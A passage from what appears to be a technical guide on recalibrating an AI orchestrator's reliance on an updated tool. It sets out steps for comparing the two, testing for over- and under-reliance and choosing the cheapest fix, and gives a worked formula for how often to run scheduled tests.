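2. Compare the tool with the orchestrator on the cases where they disagree. After the update in the example, about 72 labelled conflicts on type A and 12 on type B would give roughly an 80% chance of a clear result for each type.
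3. Work out the new best rule for each type. If there are too few new cases, combine them with the old record, giving the old record less weight the more likely the update was to change the tool.
4. Test the full orchestrator with the updated tool for both over-reliance and under-reliance.
5. Apply the cheapest correction that passes the same test, and retrain only if none does.

In the example, the quickest correction is to stop giving the orchestrator the tool's answers on type A questions, which would raise its score from 67.5% to 75%. If a gate then made it accept the tool's answers on type B, the score would return to 85%.

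The right interval for scheduled tests depends on how often harmful changes occur and how much each one costs. Let k be the cost of a test, λ the average number of harmful changes per day, and L the daily loss until someone notices. A change that arrives at a random moment goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so the total cost is lowest when the number of days between tests is about

√(2k / (λL)).

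Suppose the orchestrator answers 1,000 questions a day, a harmful change occurs every 100 days on average, and each change reduces the number of right answers by 175 a day, as in the example. If a test costs as much as 10 wrong answers, the developer should run one about every three and a half days. If harmful changes occurred every 400 days on average, the interval would double to about a week.
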